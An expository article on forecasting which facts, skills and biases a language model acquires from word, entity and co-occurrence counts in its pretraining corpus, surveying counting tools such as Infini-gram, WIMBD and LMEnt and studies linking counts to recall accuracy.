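# Predicting which behaviors a language model acquires from its pretraining data

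## What it means to forecast behavior from training text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of text, the pretraining corpus, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude through post-training, which uses instructions, human preferences or rewards.

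A forecast is a claim, fixed before training, about how a language model will behave, such as which facts it will recall, which skills and biases it will have, or whether it will do anything dangerous. Anyone who has the training corpus could try to make one by counting what the corpus contains. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) reserves the word "forecasting" for statements about a model's future behavior, because "predicting" already describes what the network does when it produces output.

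### Why counts should predict anything

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its cross-entropy loss. At each position in the corpus, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is almost zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls.

Suppose that a corpus contains the phrase "the nurse said that" a hundred times, and that "she" follows it 70 times and "he" 30 times. A model that gives probability p to "she" and 1 − p to "he" has an average loss on this phrase of

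L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7. Since the curve bends upward everywhere, that point is the minimum. The loss there is 0.611, compared with 0.693 for an even split. Putting 0.9 on "she" gives a loss of 0.765, worse than the even split, because the 30 sentences with "he" then add so much to the loss. Complete certainty in "she" makes the loss infinite. The model therefore does best by matching the proportions in the text rather than putting all the probability on the more common word. However large the model is, its loss cannot fall below 0.611 unless something earlier in the text helps to tell the "she" sentences from the "he" sentences.

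The same holds for every context in a corpus. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* that the cross-entropy loss has a single minimum, where the model's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities of the text. For a finite corpus, *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) writes each of those probabilities as the number of times a token follows a context divided by the number of times the context occurs. This is the basic reason to think that counting could predict a model's behavior.

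*MISGENDERED* (2023), a study of how models handle pronouns, reports counts of 161.9 million for "he" and 68.0 million for "she" in the Pile, a widely used open corpus. That is about 70 to 30 in favor of "he", the reverse of the nurse example. A model trained on the Pile could still favor "she" after "the nurse said that", because the loss depends on conditional frequency, meaning how often each pronoun followed that phrase, and not on how common each pronoun is overall.

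*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that such pairings affect behavior. The researchers used OLMo 2, whose corpus and intermediate versions are public. They swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned professions the model stereotyped by gender, then repeated a short piece of pretraining on the altered text. Before the swap, the model was better at working out whom a pronoun referred to when the sentence fitted the stereotype. This advantage shrank after the swap in both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions.

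### How closely real models follow word counts

The most literal way to use these counts is an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the example of "Sherlock Holmes", where the model samples the next word from all the words that followed the name in the corpus, in proportion to their counts. Long contexts seldom repeat, so when there is no match the model "backs off", dropping the oldest word until the shorter context matches. If none does, it uses plain word frequencies (unigrams).

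Modern models' output often resembles that of such a table, though they do not store one. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) trained transformers, the dominant type of language model, and compared their predictions with rules built from n-gram counts. Some rules ignored certain words in the context or treated them as wildcards. The best-fitting rule had the same top word as the model 79% of the time on TinyStories, a corpus of synthetic children's stories, and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. These percentages do not measure forecasting accuracy, because Nguyen chose the best rule for each context after seeing the model's prediction. Predictions also tended to be closer to the corpus proportions for more frequent contexts, though the gap varied widely except at the highest counts.

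Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used one fixed formula instead. They studied 1,418 checkpoints, snapshots of a model saved during training. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, used three architectures (transformers, Mamba and RWKV) and were trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText. For each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the log-probability of words in ordinary English sentences that did not occur in the training data. They then fitted a linear regression with three predictors: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to its context. They used about 78,000 words to fit the regression and another 39,000 to check it.

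At its best, the formula explains 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model, and it does almost as well on held-out words. This peak comes early in training, when the models' predictions depend most on word frequency. As training continues, the weight of the 5-gram probability rises, the weight of word frequency falls, and the overall fit drops before leveling off. After the first steps of training, the fit stays above 50% for every model. It drops most in the largest Pythia models (the family trained on the Pile), at the stage when they start to beat the smaller ones on standard tests. What the counts fail to explain later in training therefore probably includes much of what makes the models useful.

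The fit barely changed when the regressions were repeated with n-grams from the corpus on which the model had not trained. Much of the 98% must therefore reflect English in general, which does not help a developer predict how the choice between two corpora will affect a model. However, when Michaelov and colleagues trained three architectures on the same text in the same order, the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onward. Architecture seems to matter little at this level, which makes forecasting from the text alone more plausible.

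### Where the simple picture breaks

A real model departs from the proportions in its corpus because it has limited capacity, because it generalizes beyond what the text states, and because developers post-train it.

*Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with k parameters and a vocabulary of ω tokens can exactly match arbitrary next-token distributions for at most k/(ω − 1) contexts. For a model with 12 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is at most about 240,000 contexts, while a corpus contains billions. The bound is less restrictive in practice, because real text is far from arbitrary and an approximate match is usually good enough. But the model still has to compress its training data, and it is most likely to lose rare items. Researchers therefore look for a threshold frequency, the share of the corpus below which a model of a given size fails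 to learn an item.

Generalization lets a model handle sentences that nobody has written before, but it can also produce odd behavior. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and the model began to act as if it were from the 19th century in general. Nobody could have predicted this by counting the political or technical statements in a list of birds.

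*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) studied such side effects systematically by fine-tuning three models toward each of 24 traits in turn and measuring how the other traits changed. For example, fine-tuning on cooperative answers made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The study also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the side effects without seeing any results. Its best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the outcomes, while using the results of the same fine-tuning on other models as the forecast gave 0.71. Both this study and the bird experiment gave a little extra training to models that were already pretrained, so they bear on pretraining only by analogy.

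Pretraining itself offers a milder case. Nadkarni and colleagues took facts that OLMo 2 had just learned and, in the latest stretch of training data, replaced every document that contained both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. The model may have learned the rest from earlier documents or from chains of statements that link the two terms indirectly. Either way, counting direct mentions in recent data misses some of the text the model learned from.

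Post-training changes the training objective, and this affects calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the questions it answers with 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models are well calibrated even for whole answers, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same response. Their explanation resembles the nurse example. A model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence, so pretraining should already have removed the error. Post-training with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, and so did having the model reason step by step before answering. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also reports that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. A forecast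 from the corpus therefore applies primarily to the base model, while most people use only the post-trained assistant.

### Why words are easier to predict than behaviors

Pretraining directly optimizes the probability of words, which can be measured at every position in a text. Behaviors are less directly tied to this objective. Flattery, for example, can be worded in thousands of ways, so it is not obvious which phrases in a corpus to count to predict it.

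Turning probabilities into actions also magnifies small errors. If a program always picks the most likely word, the model in the nurse example writes "she" every time, not 70% of the time. It would also write "she" every time if the corpus had been split 51 to 49, but a 49 to 51 split would make it write the other pronoun every time. A forecast that is off by two percentage points can therefore still predict every output correctly, or it can get them all wrong.

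*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds a related problem in multiple-choice tests. As models grow, the log-probability of the correct answer changes predictably, but accuracy does not, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3, the model gets the question right when the most likely wrong answer has 0.2 and gets it wrong when that answer has 0.4. A forecast of accuracy therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one.

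Word frequencies in a training corpus can help predict benchmark scores. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on four corpora and measured how closely each corpus's word frequencies matched those of ten benchmarks. A closer match went with higher accuracy on every benchmark. They then filtered two of the corpora to bring their word frequencies closer to those of a set of seven tests. For each bit by which the mismatch shrank, accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points on one corpus, DCLM, and by about 8 on the other, FineWeb-Edu. A forecast for FineWeb-Edu based on the DCLM figure would therefore have been right about the direction of the effect but would have greatly overestimated its size. The measure also failed to rank corpora on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English, and the paper leaves open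 whether the relationship survives post-training.

### Explanations, held-out predictions and forecasts

Shmueli (2011) complains in *To Explain or to Predict?* that many disciplines assume a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. The same confusion can easily arise in work on training data, so it helps to ask what the researchers already knew when they made their claim.

In an explanation after the fact, researchers see a behavior in a finished model and then look in the training data for a count or a set of documents that accounts for it. Nguyen's rules are of this kind. With enough candidate counts, some will fit by luck. Retraining on altered data, as in the pronoun experiment, is much stronger evidence because it shows cause and effect, but the researchers still chose the professions after seeing where the model was biased.

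Researchers can go a step further by fitting a relationship on some of a model's outputs and testing it on held-out ones, as Michaelov and colleagues did with their 39,000 extra words. This guards against a formula that fits only the examples used to build it. The test still requires a trained model, and success does not show that the formula would hold for another corpus or model size.

Researchers making a forecast have only the text, the training plan and their experience with earlier models. They must commit to the forecast before training begins, and it can turn out to be wrong. The forecasts about fine-tuning that Hunter and colleagues obtained from Claude come close to this, since Claude had no access to the results.

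A forecast can be made before a model exists, before it is released, or before the forecasters see the outcomes. On March 6, 2026, before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) registered predictions about the model's behavior. The team then improved its method and registered new predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised predictions were valuable because they were blind, although they came after deployment. The model already existed when the team made both sets.

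### Who would use a forecast

The most obvious users of these forecasts are developers choosing data, since a large pretraining run costs too much to repeat for every candidate mixture. Often they only need to rank the mixtures. Kim and colleagues tried their word-matching filter on the web portion of the data for a later training stage of a 30-billion-parameter model. With 200 billion tokens instead of about 2 trillion, the model scored 48.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 48.6% for the full mixture. On the older MMLU, it scored 74.3%, compared with 75.6% for the full mixture.

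Safety teams have the harder job of determining whether a body of text will teach a model something harmful while there is still time for data filtering (removing or masking the text). Reading the data may not be enough. *From Data to Behavior* (2026), which proposes predicting unintended behaviors before fine-tuning, reports that neither human annotators nor frontier models could reliably spot the risks in data that looked benign. A ranking of corpora is of limited use to these teams because even the least harmful one may be unacceptable, and the behaviors that worry them most may be rare.

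Outside auditors would use a forecast to check a developer's account of its model. They would need the prediction and the scoring rule in writing before the results arrive, and access to the corpus or at least to counts from it. Nadkarni and colleagues could run their experiments because OLMo 2's data and checkpoints are public, but most leading developers publish neither.

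## Choosing what to count and counting it

Suppose a developer wants to predict whether a model will know that the quarterback Josh Allen plays for the Buffalo Bills. This fact may appear in the corpus in thousands of forms, many of which use neither full name. The developer therefore has to choose a unit, the thing to count, and a window, the stretch of text within which two things count as occurring together.

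### Units and windows

The simplest unit is an exact string. A program can count strings without judging their meaning, which makes them the right unit for finding copied text. They work less well for knowledge, because most things have several names. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead counted entities (particular people, places, organizations or works), merging "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." into one total. In the corpus behind OLMo 2, they found 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg.

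An entity count measures how much a model reads about something, but that amount may have little to do with a particular fact about it. For example, one corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, though Brazil has about 15 times the area. To forecast recall of a single fact, researchers can count the passages that mention both its subject and its answer. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) found that this co-occurrence count tracked accuracy on factual questions better than a count of either entity alone.

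Skills and attitudes have no subject and answer to search for, so the unit counted has to be a topic or a type of document. Counting a topic requires a classifier or a list of terms, and the two can give different counts. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) looked for toxic language in ten corpora. Depending on the corpus, they found it in 1% to 16.5% of documents with a classifier and in 0.01% to 16.6% with a fixed taxonomy. Counting types of document is easier where the corpus records each page's web address, but the result still depends on whether pages or tokens are counted. In C4, a widely used web corpus, the New York Times site supplies the most pages and Google's patent site the most tokens.

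Two names in the same sentence are probably related, but counting only pairs within a sentence misses many statements, because a writer who names someone once will often write "he" or "she" in the next sentence. Counting pairs across the whole document includes those statements, but it also includes pairs that have no connection. The longest document in the Pile is an encyclopedia of more than 28 million tokens, so thousands of unrelated people and places co-occur in it. A model that reads 2,048 tokens at a time would receive it in nearly 14,000 pieces and would never see most of those pairs together.

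The window that most closely matches how the model is trained is the chunk, the run of tokens it processes as one unit. But many developers join documents end to end before cutting them into chunks, so a chunk can contain text from unrelated documents. Another compromise is a fixed distance in tokens, which ignores sentence and paragraph boundaries.

### How the tools count

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine for exact strings that uses a suffix array, which sorts all the suffixes of a text alphabetically. A suffix is everything from some position to the end of the text. "The cat and the dog" has five suffixes, and in alphabetical order they begin with "and", "cat", "dog", "the cat" and "the dog". Suffixes that begin with the same phrase, like the two that begin with "the", are always next to each other, so a phrase's count is the length of its block in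 the sorted list. The program finds each end of the block by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

The index stores only the text and the sorted positions, and uses 7 bytes per token. Liu and colleagues built it for four open corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase has one token or a thousand. The engine can also return documents that match phrases combined with AND and OR.

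Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, gave up some of that speed to save space. Their index compresses the text as it sorts it and is 44% of the original's size, which let them make 46 terabytes of text searchable. Counting a short string takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting a thousand-byte string takes up to 25 seconds. They used the index to look for test questions in web text, cutting each test entry into overlapping 50-character pieces and searching for every piece. Contamination reached 40% in SQuAD, a reading test.

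The two indexes miscount in different ways. Infini-gram searches tokens, and many tokenizers encode a word differently at the start of a line or in capitals, so a search for one form misses the others. The smaller index searches raw bytes, so a search for "Iran" also matches "Iranian".

WIMBD, the platform that Elazar and colleagues built, has a search tool and a counting tool. The search tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. To find documents that contain two words, the tool selects those that appear on both lists. The result is usually a count of documents, so a page that mentions Paris fifty times counts once.

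The counting tool reads the entire corpus in parallel and adds up the results. This suits questions with no search phrase, such as which 10-grams are most common. There are too many different 10-grams to keep in memory, so the program stores a short numerical code for each one. When two 10-grams get the same code, their counts merge. Counts of single words are more accurate because there are fewer different words, so fewer of them share a code.

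Neither system distinguishes Buffalo the city from Buffalo the team. That requires entity linking, which matches each mention in a text to an entry in a database of entities. For LMEnt, Gottesman and colleagues labeled English Wikipedia (3.6 billion tokens) using three sources. Hyperlinks, which human editors added, are the most reliable but usually mark only the first mention in an article. For other names, a trained linker uses the surrounding words to select the most likely entity. A third program resolves coreference by grouping expressions such as "the team" and "their" with the name they refer to. The labeling happens before the article is split into chunks, so an "Allen" late in the article still gets the right label. The labels cover about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities.

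The labeling took five days on eight high-end GPUs. At the same speed, those GPUs would take about 15 years to label the tokens used to train OLMo 2. Counting entities in a corpus of that size therefore requires far more hardware, a linker that uses less compute, or counting only a sample.

### One fact, several counts

Gottesman and colleagues illustrate their method with the Wikipedia article on Josh Allen. It opens by introducing "Joshua Patrick Allen" as a quarterback for the Buffalo Bills. The next three sentences report that "the Bills" selected him in 2018, that during his "Buffalo tenure" he led "the team" to six playoff appearances, and that in 2020 he led "the Bills" to "their" first division title since 1995. A later passage describes his support for a children's hospital in the city of Buffalo. The table shows what each approach should find in the two passages and the article's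 title. The numbers come from reading the text, not running the software.

| Approach | Unit and window | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | The string "Josh Allen plays for the Buffalo Bills" | 0 |
| Infini-gram | The string "Buffalo Bills" | 1 |
| Infini-gram | The string "Buffalo" | 4, of which 2 mean the city |
| WIMBD | Documents with both "Josh Allen" and "Buffalo Bills" | 1 |
| LMEnt | Chunks that mention both the player and the team | 1 |
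| LMEnt's labels | Sentences that mention both the player and the team | 4 |
| LMEnt's labels | Mentions of the team under any name | 6 |

The most informative count depends on how the model learns. It is four if the model learns a little each time it has to predict something about the pair, and one if learning depends on how many independent sources state the fact. The ratios between the counts vary from fact to fact, because some entities have many nicknames and others share a name with something more famous, so a forecaster can't simply rescale one count into another.

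Gottesman and colleagues compared LMEnt with plain string searches that approximate infini-gram and WIMBD. They retrieved chunks for 1,000 entities and had a language model judge whether each chunk really mentioned the entity. LMEnt found more correct chunks for 66.3% to 80.4% of the entities, depending on the string search, though the advantage was often only a few chunks for rare entities. As they retrieved more chunks per entity, LMEnt's precision stayed at 97% or above, while the precision of a case-sensitive search for the full name fell to 84%.

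Adding aliases to the string search made it worse, and when the search also ignored capitals, precision fell to 27%. Aliases can be ambiguous. Those for Buffalo, New York, include "City of Light", a common name for Paris. Merging names, as Chan and colleagues did for countries, is safer when few of the names are ambiguous.

### Does the name or the entity matter more?

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions using different names for the same entity (its surface forms), taken from Wikipedia's redirect pages. Pythia-12B, for example, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Spelling variants changed the outcome less often than aliases and abbreviations did.

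The researchers then ran an entity linker over the Pile, using a method from Kandpal and colleagues (2023). For each question, they counted how often the text mentioned the subject under any name (entity frequency) and under the exact name in the question (surface frequency). Pythia-12B's accuracy correlated with the logarithms of both counts, at 0.218 for entity frequency and 0.183 for surface frequency. For questions that used the title of the Wikipedia article, the figures were 0.244 and 0.197, a statistically significant difference. Once the researchers controlled for entity frequency, the title's frequency had almost no correlation with accuracy. Text that calls Guetta by one name therefore seems to help the model answer questions that call him by another.

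Over all questions, surface frequency correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy than entity counts did in the 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. Both correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.218 accounts for less than 5% of the variance in accuracy, partly because the count covers only the subject and not the answer. The researchers also had to drop every case in which either count was zero, which left 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name and excluded most of the rarest names, for which a forecast would be most useful.

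### Stand-ins for a secret corpus

When a developer keeps its corpus secret, outsiders have to estimate frequency indirectly, often from the number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page. Page views can be a poor measure of how much text a model has seen about an entity, because a news event can multiply them without adding much text. They also don't measure how often the entity appears with a given answer. Gottesman and colleagues found that page views tracked accuracy less closely than their co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia did. This was true even for three models trained on much more than Wikipedia, for which those counts were only an approximation. Counting pairs in an open corpus may therefore be the best substitute when the real one is unavailable.

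For academic subjects, a forecaster could estimate how much the corpus covers a topic by counting the scholarly works on it. This would overstate coverage of subjects that generate many papers and little other text, and understate coverage of singers and footballers. Many scholarly works are also behind paywalls, so they may be in a bibliographic database but not in the corpus.

General word-frequency lists are the easiest to use. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, took the frequency of country names from a list based on web pages, Wikipedia and news. They gave 31 models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London," and then asked for the capital. Seventeen of the models gave the memorized answer clearly more often for countries with common names. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These models were reportedly trained on 36 trillion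 tokens, so they may know even the least-mentioned countries well, or the list may not match Qwen's data. The researchers could not tell which without the corpus. Such lists also count words rather than entities, so the frequency of "Jordan" includes mentions of Michael Jordan.

### How counts go wrong

Even a count over the full corpus can miss text from which a model could learn the fact. For example, a page might identify Allen only as "the Bills quarterback", without using his name. A model may also infer a fact from two others, as OLMo 2 may have done in Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment.

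Accidental co-occurrence can inflate a count. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes a system that scores a model's sentences. It extracts the subject and object of each sentence, discards the relation between them, and counts how often their words appear within a fixed distance of each other in a corpus. Einstein was born in Ulm, but "Einstein was born in Berlin" would probably score well because he lived in Berlin for years and many texts mention the two together.

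Reading a random sample of matches is an easy way to check for false ones. Elazar and colleagues read 100 matches per corpus for a pattern meant to find phone numbers. In C4, 92% were real phone numbers, but in a collection of image captions only 7% were. They scaled their counts accordingly. This check does not detect anything the search missed.

Duplicates are real text, so whether to count them depends on the purpose of the count. A count of exposures should include them, because a model trained on the dataset is trained on every copy, but a count of independent statements should not. The choice makes a large difference in the Pile, where more than 60% of the documents have at least one exact copy, partly because its creators deliberately repeated some sources. These 139 million documents contain only 64.6 million different texts. Removing exact copies still leaves near-duplicates. C4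 has no exact copies, but it contains large groups of pages generated from one template, such as those of a reverse phone lookup site.

Sampling saves time but can miss rare items. For OLMo 2, Nishida and colleagues counted names in a random 10% of the documents. A name that occurs in ten documents of the full corpus has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of being missing from such a sample. A count of zero in the sample therefore does not mean that the name was absent from the training data.

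Turning a count into a share of the corpus adds another source of error, because the total number of tokens depends on how a program splits the text. Elazar and colleagues count 286 billion tokens in the Pile, and Liu and colleagues count 380 billion. Dividing the same number of mentions by the first total gives a share about a third higher than dividing by the second.

Developers often repeat some sources and use only part of others, so the number of times a fact appears in the corpus may differ from the number of times it appears in training. Suppose a fact appears 1,000 times in an encyclopedia that is repeated three times in training, and 10,000 times in web pages of which only a quarter are used. The corpus contains 11,000 mentions, but the model is trained on about 5,500. Chan and colleagues avoid this error by counting only the text a model had been trained on up to each checkpoint.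 LMEnt goes further and links every chunk of text to the training step that used it. Before training, a forecaster can correct the counts only with the developer's plan for how much of each source to use and how often to repeat it.

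## Forecasting which facts a model will recall

A developer who wants to predict whether a model will say where Dante was born needs to turn a count of relevant pretraining text into a probability. To learn how the two are related, researchers take a trained model whose pretraining corpus is public, count the text relevant to each of thousands of questions, and calculate the share of questions the model answers correctly at each count.

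### From document counts to accuracy

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents relevant to each trivia question and compared the counts with the accuracy of models of up to 176 billion parameters. They treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both the question's main entity and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. Accuracy rose by an average of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, five times as much text on every subject would add only about 7 points.

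To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers had people answer the questions with the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas the models did worst on these. When the two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned either one no longer predicted the models' accuracy.

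Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether relevant documents cause a model to answer correctly. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, sampled 100 questions from each tenfold range of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions with few, which the first model had mostly answered wrong.

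This is good evidence that the text causes the recall, but the deletions removed about 30% of C4, because some pairs of entities share an enormous number of documents. The second model therefore also lost a great deal of other text about the same people and places. Deleting all the relevant documents also doesn't show what happens when their count falls by half.

The counts were rough. In a hand-checked sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. A count of ten may therefore include only three or four documents that state the fact.

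Ranking facts by their counts gives much the same order in different corpora, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the Pile, C4, OpenWebText and the English part of BLOOM's corpus. This supports using an open corpus as a substitute for a secret one, but it also means the counts will seldom give a clear reason to choose one web corpus over another.

Larger models were more accurate at every count of relevant documents. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, though the same paper gives 10^15 elsewhere. Both figures are at least thousands of times the size of the largest model used to fit the trend, so a small error in the slope would change the estimate greatly.

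### How exposures add up

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how models learn and forget individual facts. They resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and inserted invented passages, such as one about a government of Mars, up to ten times at intervals of 100 steps. The log-probability of the invented fact jumped after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. The drop was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model forgot about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

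A fact that appears often in the pretraining data recurs before the gain from its last appearance has faded, so its probability builds up until it exceeds that of the rival answers. This may never happen for a rare enough fact (see the next section). Each appearance raised the probability more in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but no more late in pretraining than early on. Chang and colleagues therefore suspect that models trained on more text recall more facts because more facts appear often enough in that text, not because the models get better at learning them.

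Gottesman and colleagues followed real facts through the training of their 1-billion-parameter LMEnt model, testing it every 20,000 steps. The model was more likely to learn frequent facts, but also more likely to forget them. It learned 8% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together only 1 to 10 times, and forgot 5.2% of those whose subject and answer had appeared together more than 1,000 times. It learned the most in the last 20,000 steps, and facts about countries peaked at a different time from facts about religions. Which facts the model recalls therefore depends partly on when training stops.

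Wording may matter too. Among facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences, the ones the model got right tended to come from text that named both entities instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". The researchers did not alter the text to test whether the wording was the cause.

Scaling the LMEnt models from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved recall of facts that appeared in at least 100 chunks, but hardly helped with rarer ones. The BLOOM models improved on rare facts as they grew, but the largest had 176 billion parameters. These results are consistent if extra capacity goes to common facts first.

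### The same facts in twelve languages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, asked OLMo-7B about 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact and language, they counted the pretraining documents that contained both the subject and the answer as written in that language. The logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability of a correct answer after 125 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the text the model was eventually trained on, and 0.93 near the end of training.

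Any single answer is either right or wrong, so the correlation of 0.93 uses probabilities averaged over many facts with similar counts. Averaging hides how much those facts differ, which makes the count look like a better predictor of individual facts than it is. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried to predict recall of each fact separately. For each language, they found the cutoff that best divided the facts the model recalled from those it missed, which was right for 60% of the facts in Spanish, 82% in English and 84% in Greek.

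Even these figures overstate how well the cutoffs predict recall, because the researchers chose each cutoff using the same facts on which they scored it. OLMo also answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked almost as well. Cutoffs also don't transfer between languages, since the best ones ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic.

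In Arabic and Greek, nearly all the forecasting errors were facts that the model recalled despite a low count. The researchers think it learned most of them in English. Its internal representations of these questions support this, because they were closer to the English versions than its representations of the rare facts it missed. A forecast for Arabic should therefore also use the English count. Many of the unexpectedly recalled facts were about continents or religions, where there are few possible answers and a guess has a fair chance of being right.

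### Reading the counts back out of a model

Frequency also affects how a model represents a fact internally. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model converts the name into a long list of numbers, which its later layers convert into "trumpet". For some relations, a single linear transformation (multiplying by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector) closely approximates this second conversion for every musician.

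Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined when this happens. For about two dozen relations, they used the transformation to edit the subject's representation, for example to make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, and recorded how often the edit worked. A relation's success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often its subjects and answers co-occurred on average, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the answer's. The edits nearly always worked once the average pair had co-occurred about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo-7B, about 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and about 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. These thresholds did not depend on how early in training the model reached them.

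High accuracy usually, but not always, went with a good linear transformation. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, even though the edits worked only 44% of the time and stars had co-occurred with their constellations only about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues then tried the reverse, inferring the counts from the model. They fitted a regression on OLMo-7B and tested it on relations left out of the fitting. Its estimate of how often an answer such as "The Beatles" appeared in the corpus was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. When they applied the same regression to GPT-J, which was trained on a different corpus, the estimates were this close 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. For a regression fitted on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%.

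The method did little better than guessing the average for co-occurrence counts, which best predict recall. Individual estimates could also be far off. Princess Diana, for example, appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the researchers asked about Prince William's mother and 131 when they asked about Prince Harry's.

If a model's weights were public, an outsider could use this to learn something about its secret training corpus. The model would already be trained, so this would be too late to forecast what it will recall, but it might help with forecasts for a successor trained on similar data.

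### A formula for size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and frequency in one equation. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex database, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. SourceVerify, an automated service, compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of 8,913 references with bibliographic records. The researchers multiplied the result of this comparison by a relevance rating to get a score between 0 and 1.

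Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the validation left out Smith's own ratings. The service agreed with human reviewers 94.4% of the time. It never accepted an invented reference, but it failed to confirm 17 real ones, all of which contained some mistake.

The researchers fitted their equation to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19.

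Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. The curve is a sigmoid, which is nearly flat where its value is close to 0 or 1 and steepest where it is 0.5.

The idea behind it is that a model stores more facts than its internal space has independent directions, so the facts overlap and interfere, and recall depends on the ratio of a fact's strength to that interference. If strength grows as a power of the fact's frequency and interference shrinks as a power of model size, the logarithm of the ratio is a weighted sum of log frequency and log size, which is the form of z. Smith and colleagues added the sigmoid to keep the score between 0 and 1 and acknowledge that other curves might fit as well.

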